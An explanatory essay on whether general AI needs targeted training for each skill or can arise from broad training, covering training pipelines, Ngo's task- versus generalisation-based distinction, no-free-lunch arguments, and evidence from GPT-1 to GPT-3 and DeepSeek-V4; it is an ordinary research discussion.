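# Does broad human-like AI require training each skill separately, or can it emerge from general training?

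## What does it mean to optimise each skill separately, and how strong is the claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of things a person can do. Forecasters disagree about how such a system would come about. Some expect developers to train for one skill after another, such as coding, law and bookkeeping, until they have covered most of what people do. Others expect that broad enough training will produce a system that can learn new skills with little extra training, much as an educated adult learns a new job. Forecasts differ partly because these two views imply very different amounts of remaining work.

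The first view, often stated as a slogan, is that AI needs separate training for every skill. This can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers make current models.

### How developers make a current model

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous and varied body of data through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according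 to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Even this stage is partly targeted at particular skills. Mathematics and program code are core parts of DeepSeek's data, and partway through, the company added records of agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after that. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from human preferences or, for verifiable tasks, from an automatic check. A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result easily and reliably, as with a program that has tests. Developers often run RL inside training environments, which are simulated tasks with tools and an automatic scorer. The *International AI Safety Report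 2026* describes these later stages as needing a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from these stages and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

The reason to pretrain a model is transfer, a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Transfer can be negative. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones declined more. Researchers call the severe form of this decline catastrophic forgetting. Part of the measured loss may be superficial, since another study in the survey found that some of the lost performance could be recovered and the underlying knowledge was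 still there.

A model can also learn a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. DeepSeek tested its larger pretrained model, before any fine-tuning or RL, on a set of school arithmetic problems with eight worked examples in the prompt. The model answered 92.6% correctly. The examples showed the form of the task, but the model's ability to do the arithmetic must have come largely from pretraining.

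*CL-bench* (2026) is a harder test, because its tasks depend on expert-written material that pretraining data should not contain. Without that material, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks. With it, the model solved fewer than 24% of the benchmark's 1,899 tasks, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), and twelve methods for retrieving, reorganising or double-checking the material added little. Missing information was rarely the problem, since only 0.4% of the requirements that the paper traced could not be derived from the supplied text. GPT-5.1 is now several releases old, so newer models probably score higher. Even so, the difference between the two scores is fair evidence that models can learn from a prompt, but only to a limited extent.

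A model loses what it learns from a prompt when the prompt is gone, unless something stores it. Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment and retaining it, as an employee does on the job. Hou and colleagues describe the classical version of the problem, in which tasks arrive one after another and the model has to fit the current one while keeping its total error on all the earlier ones low, although most of the earlier data is gone. Newer systems often leave the weights unchanged and store lessons outside them, in a memory or a library of reusable procedures.

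Results with this approach are mixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent with fixed weights and an external memory that turned corrections into lasting gains. With the model Mistral Large, its first-attempt success rate was 2.6 times that of a system that only looked things up in a static store. That is a weak baseline, since a static store learns nothing. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Continual Learning Bench*. They found that agents often overfitted to their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned, and that plain in-context learning beat the systems built for managing memory.

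Developers can work on this weakness directly. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that RL on verifiable tasks can refine how an agent uses its retained experience. Learning on the job then becomes a skill that developers target, which slightly blurs the line between general and targeted training.

### Ngo's distinction and the cost of a new task

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, named the two approaches in his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no task-specific training by generalising from previous experience. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is a powerful and general technology, but someone still has to design each way of applying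 it. Computers are similar, since one machine can run any program but someone has to write each program.

Ngo regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because how people divide work into tasks is arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained by playing against itself and then faced humans, who play differently. We can count that as one task, or as two tasks with successful generalisation between them.

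Ngo's phrase "little or no task-specific training" is also unclear about whose effort should be small. Several colleagues questioned him about this in comments on his draft, which he later published in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, took the phrase to mean little human effort, so the system might still need to read about the task and practise it. Ngo replied that he meant little effort by the system as well. He contrasted a couple of subjective weeks or months with the many subjective centuries that AI systems had needed to master the video game StarCraft. Subjective time is the amount of experience a system goes through, however fast the computer runs it.

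Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, proposed a different test: whether a system "can cheaply succeed in new tasks". He pointed out that compute and interaction with the real world are both expensive, and he separated human time from compute time. Training led by people uses a lot of both. Copying the weights of an existing system uses almost no human time and little compute. Training led by other AI systems, a possibility he raised, would use almost no human time but a lot of compute. Matthew Graves wanted to count only developer effort. Ngo objected that this would hide how long an agent must spend on a task before becoming good at it, which was the quantity he cared about.

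Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the practice, compute and human work that a system needs to reach human level on a task outside its training. These can change independently. A thousand copies of a system can get through 20,000 hours of simulated practice in 20 hours, but extra chips cannot speed up practice that requires closing a real company's books at the end of the month. Human work depends on wages and on how many people know the job well enough to teach it. Gleave observed that if hardware became abundant enough, the difference between copying weights and training afresh might hardly matter.

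Pretraining doesn't count toward the learning each task requires, because all later tasks share it. Likewise, a bookkeeper's schooling doesn't count toward what they must learn to settle in at a new firm.

### Three positions on the learning cost

Let C be the resources a broadly trained system needs to learn a new task, C₀ the resources needed to learn it from scratch, and Cₕ the resources a suitable person needs. In these terms, the slogan about separate skills has a strong reading and a weak one, and a third position opposes both. These names are only labels, since the literature has no settled terms for the positions.

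- Strong reading: C is about equal to C₀. Training on one task gives no useful head start on another, so breadth is the sum of separately trained skills.
- Weak reading: C is far below C₀ but still well above Cₕ. General training gives a real head start, but human-level performance on each skill still takes data, feedback or practice aimed at that skill.
- General-training view: C is close to Cₕ. With broad enough training, a system learns a new skill about as cheaply as a person does, without developers having targeted it.

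Suppose an AI system starts a bookkeeping job at a firm whose accounts, software and approval rules are new to it. On the strong reading, nothing from pretraining or other jobs helps, so developers have to simulate the firm's accounts and let the system practise until it has learned everything, including what an invoice is. On the weak reading, the pretrained model already knows double-entry bookkeeping and can read the invoices, but it keeps mishandling the firm's many exceptions until engineers rebuild the firm's software as a training environment and accountants mark thousands of entries. On the general-training view, the system reads last year's ledger, asks a colleague about unusual items, and makes fewer mistakes in its second month than in its first, even if the developer has never heard of the firm. This requires effective continual learning, because the system has to retain corrections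 from one month to the next.

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how far apart the positions are.

| | Practice | Compute | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human bookkeeper | 200 hours | none | 20 hours of a colleague's help |
| Strong reading | 2,000,000 hours | $5,000,000 | 20,000 hours |
| Weak reading | 20,000 hours | $50,000 | 1,000 hours |
| General-training view | 200 hours | $500 | 20 hours |

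A rich company could pay any of these costs for one job, but the differences become much larger across a thousand different jobs. At 2,000 working hours a year, the strong reading then implies $5 billion of compute and 10,000 person-years of human work. The weak reading implies $50 million of compute and 500 person-years, and at $100 an hour that human work costs twice as much as the compute. The general-training view implies $500,000 of compute and ten person-years of work, which employers supply a few hours at a time in the ordinary course of showing a newcomer around.

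Ngo's remark about AlphaZero is a problem for the strong reading. If bookkeeping at the next firm counts as a new task, the strong reading implies that experience at the first firm doesn't help there, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that all bookkeeping is one task. But the same reply can be extended to all office work, and then to everything that involves reading and writing, until every observed case of transfer falls inside a single task and the claim rules nothing out. To be testable, the strong reading needs a list of tasks drawn up in advance, and a list of ordinary occupations would be enough.

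The words "broad enough" also make the general-training view hard to refute. Whenever a system fails to learn a new job with little extra training, a supporter can say that its original training was too narrow. The view becomes testable once someone says how broad the training must be, or at least predicts that the extra training needed for a new job falls steadily as the original training broadens.

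### Necessary, or convenient for now

All three positions are about what a system needs, not what developers currently do, though arguments about AI progress often confuse the two. Separate training is necessary for a skill if no feasible amount of general training would bring a system to human level on it without work aimed at that skill. It is much easier to show that separate training is convenient, meaning cheaper or more reliable today, and this is compatible with the general-training view.

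DeepSeek's V4 models illustrate the difference. After pretraining, the company produced separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning followed by RL with prompts and rewards from that area. It then merged more than ten of these specialists into one model by distillation, a method in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of teacher models. The student writes its own attempts, and training minimises the weighted sum

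L = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities for each next token lie from those of teacher i, and wᵢ is the weight that the developers give to that teacher. On a mathematics problem the student in effect learns from the mathematics specialist, and on a programming problem from the coding specialist.

Training specialists one skill at a time and then merging them resembles the task-based approach, but all of DeepSeek's specialists build on the same pretraining, which would be a waste of money if the strong reading were true. The previous version's pipeline included a mixed RL stage, which DeepSeek replaced with distillation. The company says distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixing RL across areas or merging weights directly. It also trained separate specialists for different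 amounts of thinking, so that one model answers at once and another reasons at length. Hardly anyone would say that brief and lengthy reasoning are separate human skills that must be acquired independently. Separate training here looks like a way to keep an engineering process under control.

None of this refutes the weak reading. DeepSeek's specialists may owe their level to the targeted stage, and more pretraining might never have replaced it. A description of a training pipeline cannot settle the question. A direct test would leave one skill out of all targeted training, increase the breadth and amount of everything else, and measure at each step how much training the model needs to learn the omitted skill. If that amount levelled off well above what a human needs, the result would favour the weak reading. If it kept falling towards the human level, targeted training was a shortcut. The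 test is hard to run cleanly, because a training set drawn from the whole internet already contains something about nearly every skill.

### Broad human-like capability

Broad human-like AI also needs a definition, and some definitions settle the dispute in advance. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview published by Filan, Ngo described three ways of understanding generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He thinks the three are connected because memorised rules of thumb are not enough for any of them. But if the definition includes quick learning, a system assembled from separately trained skills cannot count as general, however many skills it has, and the general-training view is true by definition.

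By a fairer definition, a system has broad human-like capability if it performs about as well as a competent person on nearly all the tasks that people do, however its developers achieved this. How much effort it takes to teach the system new tasks is a separate question. That effort affects how the system gains its broad coverage and how it keeps it as firms change their software and new occupations appear. A system that takes a lot of effort to teach needs a permanent workforce to retrain it, while one that takes little keeps up through use.

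"Human-level" is a useful description of performance on a named task, but it is misleading when applied to a whole system, as the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in his comments on Ngo's draft. People can speak of human intelligence as a single quantity because cognitive skills are strongly correlated across the human population. An AI system with a very different profile of skills has no obvious place on that scale, yet "human-level" suggests that it is about as good as a person at every skill.

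Current systems, by contrast, are usually described as jagged, meaning that their ability differs greatly between tasks that people find about equally hard. In people, one kind of skill often predicts similar skills, as Melanie Mitchell notes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, but in AI it often does not. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses an extreme case that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere. Schneider uses the idea to argue against the assumption that AI must progress in a line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence.

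Ngo defends the single scale as a first approximation. He says in the interview that size has many dimensions too, yet it still makes sense to call some machines bigger than people. A single scale is less useful for forecasting the last tasks a system will master, because an average can rise far above the human level while some tasks remain out of reach. Garfinkel thought it possible that AI systems would be extremely good at most things before they were even adequate at everything people can do.

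## Which arguments from principle favour separate skills, and which favour general training?

Researchers cannot easily exclude one skill fully from a model's training and then measure what the model needs to learn it, so both sides have also argued from principle. Their arguments draw on mathematics, human evolution and the nature of particular jobs. None of these arguments can be used to calculate how much training a model needs to learn bookkeeping, but some make one of the three positions hard to defend, and others show what would have to be true for a position to be right.

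### No free lunch

The best-known mathematical argument for separate skills comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They studied algorithms that search for the best of many options, such as the shortest delivery route. Let X be a finite set of options and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function f that gives each option a score. An algorithm tries options one at a time, never tries the same one twice, and chooses the next from the scores it has seen so far. It knows nothing else about f. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as follows, for any two algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, any performance measure c and any performance level k:

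Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

The sum runs over every possible problem f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a has seen after m tries, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which an algorithm reaches performance level k, and the two counts are always equal. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm does equally well, including one that picks at random. Similar theorems cover supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples how to label new ones.

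For example, suppose one of four boxes contains a prize, and each box is equally likely to hold it. You will need 2.5 tries on average to find the prize, whatever order you open the boxes in, because finding one empty doesn't help you work out which of the others holds it.

As an argument for separate skills, the theorem is usually put to work like this:

1. No learning algorithm beats the others on average over all problems.
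2. An algorithm that does well on some problems must therefore rely on assumptions that suit those problems and fail on others.
3. Different human skills are different problems and need different assumptions.
4. So each skill needs its own training, or even its own algorithm.

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards made a version of this argument in a podcast interview, saying that a learning algorithm will be either good at some things and bad at others, or mediocre at everything. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the interview in *Response to Blake Richards*.

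The third step is the weak one, because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all possible problems have no pattern at all. Human tasks are a tiny and unusual selection of them. Igel and Toussaint show that when all the problems in a selection are equally likely, the theorem applies exactly when the selection is closed under permutation. This means that if the selection contains a problem, it also contains every problem you can make by shuffling that problem's scores among the options. The four boxes satisfy this condition, but few selections do. With four options and two possible scores there are 16 problems and 65,535 ways to select one or more of them, and only 31 of those selections qualify. The share shrinks extremely fast as the number of options grows. The theorem does not apply if neighbouring options never differ in score by as much as the best and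 worst options do. Delivery routes probably meet that condition, since swapping two stops rarely turns the best route into the worst.

David Wolpert thinks people draw too much comfort from the fact that real problems have some structure, because knowing this does not tell you which algorithm suits that structure (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back part of the data and picks the algorithm that best predicts it. Averaged over all possible problems, picking the algorithm that predicts it worst would work just as well. Nobody would do that, so everyone is relying on some assumption about the world, though Wolpert thinks nobody has ever stated it formally. To answer the no-free-lunch argument well, you therefore have to say what structure real tasks share.

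Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, answer that real data are simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Fewer than one in a million random bit strings can be shortened by 21 bits or more, while real datasets compress heavily. Neural networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images with no meaningful spatial layout, and networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels. OpenAI's GPT-3 was biased towards number sequences that short formulas generate, and even untrained language models had some of the same bias.

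These experiments are good evidence that one learning algorithm can serve many fields, but weaker evidence of transfer between them. A network trained on airline delays and one trained on clicks can share a design even if training one doesn't help the other. The strong reading rules out only that help, so it is compatible with a shared design.

A defender of separate skills might still object that experience of old tasks gives no logical guarantee about new ones. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a function f maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to values in the same range, and we have seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give f(0) = 0, as most people would guess, with the same share for every other possible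 value. Solving many earlier problems doesn't help, because the sequence of problems is itself a function whose next value could be anything. Any learner that does better than chance starts with a preference that it did not get from data.

This also applies to a specialist, which has to predict cases it hasn't seen too, so the theorem doesn't favour separate training over general training. It does limit what "general" can mean. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no notion of general learning is independent of a range of tasks, so anyone who claims that a system can learn "any task" has to name the range. That is right, but the general-training view can easily accept it, since its range is the tasks that people do. Richards also grants in the interview that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones, and that nobody has a proof about the tasks we care about.

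### Whether human intelligence is itself specialised

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are a poor model of generality because evolution tuned them for the tasks that mattered to survival and left them bad at most others. Even Magnus Carlsen, they say, seems good at chess only in comparison with other people, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily. They also argue that any learner has limited capacity and energy, so one that spreads them over many tasks will lose to one that concentrates on a single task, at that task. They conclude that AI developers should build specialists, such as DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, and combine them where necessary.

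In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and that under real constraints they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

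We can't infer much from either side's claim about how much training an AI system would need to learn a human job. The functions that one learner can handle are a small share of all possible functions, but nobody needs an AI system to handle most of those. A learner that could master anything given unlimited time might still need centuries to learn bookkeeping.

The argument about resources matters more. Goldfeder and colleagues trace negative transfer partly to tasks competing for a network's capacity. They also point to models that send each input to a small part of the network, which they see as specialisation within an apparently general system. This makes it plausible that the best protein-folding system will always be a specialist. But an AI system can match a person at folding laundry without being the best possible system for that task. Their argument that energy spread over infinitely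 many tasks leaves nothing for each also loses its force for a finite list of occupations, particularly when many of them require the same skills, such as reading, arithmetic and dealing with people.

The paper proposes that the field aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. The measure of success would be how quickly the system learns new skills. The proposed route combines self-supervised learning, in which a system learns generic knowledge by predicting parts of its data from other parts, with world models, which simulate how an environment will respond to actions. Both depend on transfer, so despite the paper's title, its programme would make no sense if the strong reading were true.

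### A few insights or a large stock of content

In a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that began on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that ability depends more on a large stock of separate content, such as facts, methods and habits, than on a few general insights. Such content builds up slowly and comes from many sources. If most of what an expert has is content, no single improvement in design will make a system good at everything. Yudkowsky expected a small number of deep improvements to improve performance in every field at once.

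Everyday experience gives Hanson some support. In the comments on *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay about how general minds might work, one reader notes that learning chess partly means learning particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help even in Go. Another says that practising one thing doesn't tend to make people better at unrelated things.

The best reply is that a system can acquire a lot of content without separate training for each piece. A medical student reads what thousands of doctors found out without repeating their work. A language model gets much of the same material from pretraining.

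A result that Ebtekar and colleagues use makes the disagreement more precise. Imagine a predictor that runs many specialist predictors at once and takes a weighted average of their forecasts, with weight wᵢ on specialist i. Measure errors by log loss, which charges a predictor 1 bit when something happens to which it gave a probability of one half, 3 bits when it gave a probability of one eighth, and so on. Then

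L(average) − L(specialist i) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

Here L is the total loss over all the data. The gap does not grow with the amount of data. If the weights favour specialists with short programs, a specialist whose program takes 20 bits gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the general predictor falls at most 20 bits behind it. But if the specialist's program includes a million bits of content that exist nowhere else, the general predictor may fall a million bits behind. Roughly, Yudkowsky thinks useful skills have short programs once you find the right ideas, while Hanson thinks they have long ones.

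The program can also be long by itself but short for someone with access to the right material. The text of *Hamlet* takes many bits to write out, but a computer with an internet connection can get it with one short command. Ebtekar and colleagues account for this in their ideal learner. They base the learner on Solomonoff induction, which weighs all possible programs and favours shorter ones. They prove that, apart from a small constant, a specialist can beat this learner only to the extent that the specialist's code contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

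On this analysis, Hanson's argument is strongest for content that nobody has written down, like the unwritten rules for approving an unusual payment at one particular firm. One general learner can pick up a great deal from books without separate training for each subject. The result is seriously limited, though, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction and the mathematics measures only data, so it puts no limit on how much computation a real system would need.

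### What people learn without having evolved to do it

Supporters of general training often argue from human evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain in a world without algebra or aircraft, yet people can learn to do algebra and fly planes. So selection for one set of tasks produced an ability to learn very different ones, and broad training might do the same for an AI system. Byrnes makes this point by noting that the human niche includes living on every continent, walking on the moon and inventing computers, none of which selection targeted.

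One objection is that much of human ability comes from culture. A reader of *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* remarks that humanity took hundreds of years to work out mathematics and engineering that a student can now learn in under four years at college. Another reader thinks four years is too low, because a competent engineer also depends on what they learned at school and usually on further training after college. The objection shows that an unaided brain is less impressive than the argument suggests, but it is weaker when applied to language models, since they also start from what earlier generations wrote.

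Another objection is that the new tasks rely on abilities that natural selection did refine. Flying an aircraft, for example, uses eyesight, balance and control of the hands. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* lists brain circuits that people seem to inherit for recognising faces, objects and places, among other things. Damage to one region can leave a person able to tell objects apart but not faces. Experience also narrows face recognition. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. If the brain needs dedicated circuits for something as basic as seeing, its generality may consist of many specialised circuits that happen to be useful beyond their original purposes.

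But the same essay reports that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. Byrnes estimates that well over 90% of the brain's volume runs algorithms that learn during a person's lifetime, and that the genome fixes most of what the rest does. Researchers who put more weight on inherited circuits would not accept that estimate, but the braille finding is still hard to explain if each part of the brain can learn only the job it evolved for.

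Evolution also needed a favourable starting point. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns one number into another. A creature survives the day if its rule returns the number it was given. If the population starts with all possible rules in equal proportions, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on a new number. They do better only if simple rules were more common at the start, which is plausible in nature because simple chemical mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones.

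The evolution argument therefore shows that a process can produce a system that learns algebra as efficiently as people do, without selecting for algebra. It does not show that pretraining is such a process, and people still learn from far less data than current models do.

### Jobs that offer too few trials

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* uses jobs like running a company to argue for the generalisation-based approach. To train a system directly for a task, developers need many attempts and a score for each. A decision to enter a new market can take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun the same year with the opposite decision. A realistic simulation would have to include the company's customers, rivals and employees. There will never be enough trials to train a chief executive the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero. People learn the job mostly by applying what they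 learned elsewhere, so a system that matches them will have to do the same.

Running more copies of the system speeds up practice in a simulator but helps little here. Training a thousand copies as chief executives would require a thousand real companies, whose shareholders would have to accept the copies' mistakes.

An executive's job offers few chances to practise, but it can be divided into parts. Negotiating, reading accounts and forecasting sales all provide faster feedback, and there are plenty of case studies and business histories to train on. A system could probably learn much of the job this way. An executive must also decide which of these things matters most this quarter and when to overrule a forecast, and there are as few chances to practise that as the whole job. But human executives also learn from very few trials, and luck accounts for some of their success, so matching them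 may be easier than the job title suggests.

Someone who holds the weak reading can also accept the whole argument and draw the opposite conclusion. If human-level performance takes targeted practice, and nobody can provide targeted practice at running a company, then AI systems will be slow to reach human level at it. The argument shows that such jobs require generalisation, but not that AI systems will generalise well enough to do them. These jobs are therefore a good place to look for a difference between the two views.

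### Why prediction should reward shared structure

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton concluded from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation keep overtaking methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. Ebtekar and colleagues quote his summary that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". In computer vision, for example, researchers once designed by hand the image features that a program should look for. Neural networks with much less built-in knowledge overtook those programs, and methods with even less have since largely replaced those networks.

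Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, though people often cite it against separate training. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson and still favour specialists. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they expect the system to keep benefiting from training on proteins in particular. AlphaZero fits both ideas, because DeepMind gave it no human strategy but trained a separate network for each game.

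"The Scaling Hypothesis", a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that broad ability should follow from scale. A model learning to predict varied text first learns common, easy patterns such as spelling and grammar. After that, it can reduce its errors further only by learning facts, and later by following the reasoning or calculation that produced the text. Larger models and more data allow it to progress further through these stages. Because the same facts and methods come up in many kinds of text, a network gains more by learning them once than by learning a separate version for each kind. With enough scale, the model should end up with widely useful methods, including ways of learning from the material in its prompt.

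One argument for general training is that a network can use the same mechanism for many tasks. Sums, for example, appear in invoices, physics homework and cricket reports. A network that learned addition separately for each would need three mechanisms, each trained on only part of the data. A shared mechanism takes less capacity and learns from all the examples. It also works on new kinds of document, such as construction estimates, which would explain how transfer arises without anyone planning it.

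Ebtekar and colleagues describe some theoretical and experimental support. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network entirely on sequences from randomly generated programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction within its context. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random search for settings that fit the data will therefore tend to find a simple function. It is unclear whether this preference extends to short programs in general and what it means for the training methods developers use.

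The argument is weaker for skills that rarely or never appear in the training data. Pretraining minimises the average error over all the data, so something that matters in one document out of ten million has almost no effect on that average. A model can therefore get very good at predicting text while remaining poor at a rare skill. It also can't learn much from text about things people do but never describe. Shared structure would still give it a head start on such tasks, but the argument doesn't show that this would always be enough to reach human level. How far the head start goes has to be tested on trained models.

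### What the two sides mean by "general"

Part of the disagreement comes from different pictures of a general mind. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses. On the compact hypothesis, a single efficient process handles every kind of real-world problem, so a system that gets better at predicting in one field gets better in many. On the ensemble hypothesis, a general mind is a combination of many narrow processes, and improvement in one field need not help in any other. The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because the human brain looks like an ensemble, though it describes its conclusions as exploratory and unconfident. It mentions that AI development under the ensemble hypothesis might resemble Eric Drexler's model, in which AI is a collection of separate services.

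A reader objected that the essay conflated two kinds of ensemble: minds with a fixed collection of narrow abilities, which might be nearly helpless outside it, and minds that might build new narrow abilities whenever they meet a new kind of problem. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about minds that build new abilities, and that improving the part that builds them would mainly make a system learn new fields faster, without making it better at the ones it already knew.

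A mind with a fixed collection of abilities fits the strong reading of the separate-skills view, while a mind that can build narrow abilities with little learning fits the general-training view, however specialised each ability is. The two differ very greatly in how much learning a new skill takes. Finding specialised parts in a brain or neural network therefore doesn't settle how much learning a new skill requires.

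Richards doubted that any one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat with you about your grandmother's latest visit. Byrnes makes a similar point about these examples, suggesting that we ask instead for a system that can build a system for each task. He imagines the mathematician John von Neumann as a young man, with the relevant literature, a cluster of computers and thirty years to spend. Von Neumann might well build a good protein-folding program. Given a robotics laboratory and another thirty years, he might build a robot traffic guard. These tasks have little in common, but working out what kind of system would solve each one, and then building it, takes many of the same skills. Byrnes uses "general" to mean not specific to one thing, rather than able to do everything.

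Von Neumann was not a typical person, and thirty years is still a long time to spend learning. Byrnes's system might still train a separate narrow program for every task, as a developer following the task-based approach would, but it would choose the data, set up the practice and correct the mistakes itself. Adam Gleave had this kind of AI-led training in mind.

### Which reading each argument affects

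Most of the arguments for general training count against the strong reading. If real tasks share simple structure, if a brain that evolved without algebra can learn algebra, or if a single network can use the same method of addition for invoices and physics homework, then C is well below C₀. The no-free-lunch theorem does not support the strong reading, because it concerns a set of problems very different from a list of occupations.

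The weak reading is consistent with all of this, since it already allows for a large head start from general training. The arguments for separate skills also give it some support. Negative transfer, unwritten knowledge and the small effect of rare skills on pretraining are all reasons why a system might stop short of human level until someone trains it for a particular job.

Only the arguments from Ngo and Byrnes seriously challenge the weak reading. If an AI system learned to run a company about as well as a person does, without having practised on thousands of companies, the claim that every skill needs targeted practice would be false. Byrnes's system would raise a different problem for the weak reading. It might need as much practice and compute for each new skill as that reading implies, but if it could organise the practice itself, people would have to do almost no work to teach it.

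## How much did training on broad data achieve without targeting tasks?

Researchers can partly measure how much extra training a general model needs for a new task, and the longest record of this comes from language models. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI built three language models with much the same method, and it relied less on training for particular tasks with each new model.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

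OpenAI pretrained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task, such as answering school exam questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning added a single output layer, and three passes through the task's examples were usually enough. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that the model set new best results on 9 of 12 datasets, beating systems designed for a single task. On a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, the best score rose from 77.6% to 86.5%.

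Pretraining clearly helped GPT-1, but the model was still trained on labelled examples for each task, with about 550,000 in the largest dataset. On one of the smaller datasets, with 2,490 examples, GPT-1 scored 56%, below the 61.7% of an older kind of network trained on several tasks together.

GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, about fifteen times as many as its predecessor. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced it, argued that researchers would find it very difficult to keep creating datasets for more and more tasks. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning. Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, has since used this step as an analogy for what broader RL might do. The results were weak. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) noted that GPT-2 answered only 4% of a set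 of factual questions correctly. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best system.

Brown and colleagues expected a larger model to do better, and built GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. They tested it in three ways, always leaving the weights unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually between 10 and 100. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. In the same three tests on TriviaQA, it answered 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% of questions correctly. Its few-shot result matched or beat that of every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up.

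These tests measure part of what a model needs to learn a new task. Fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, while GPT-3 did well on many tasks with a few dozen. But as with DeepSeek's arithmetic test, the model may not have learned much from the prompt. On TriviaQA, GPT-3's score with no examples was already nine tenths of its final score. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises tasks from pretraining. They found that examples usually helped larger models more than smaller ones, which suggests that the ability to use a prompt improves with scale.

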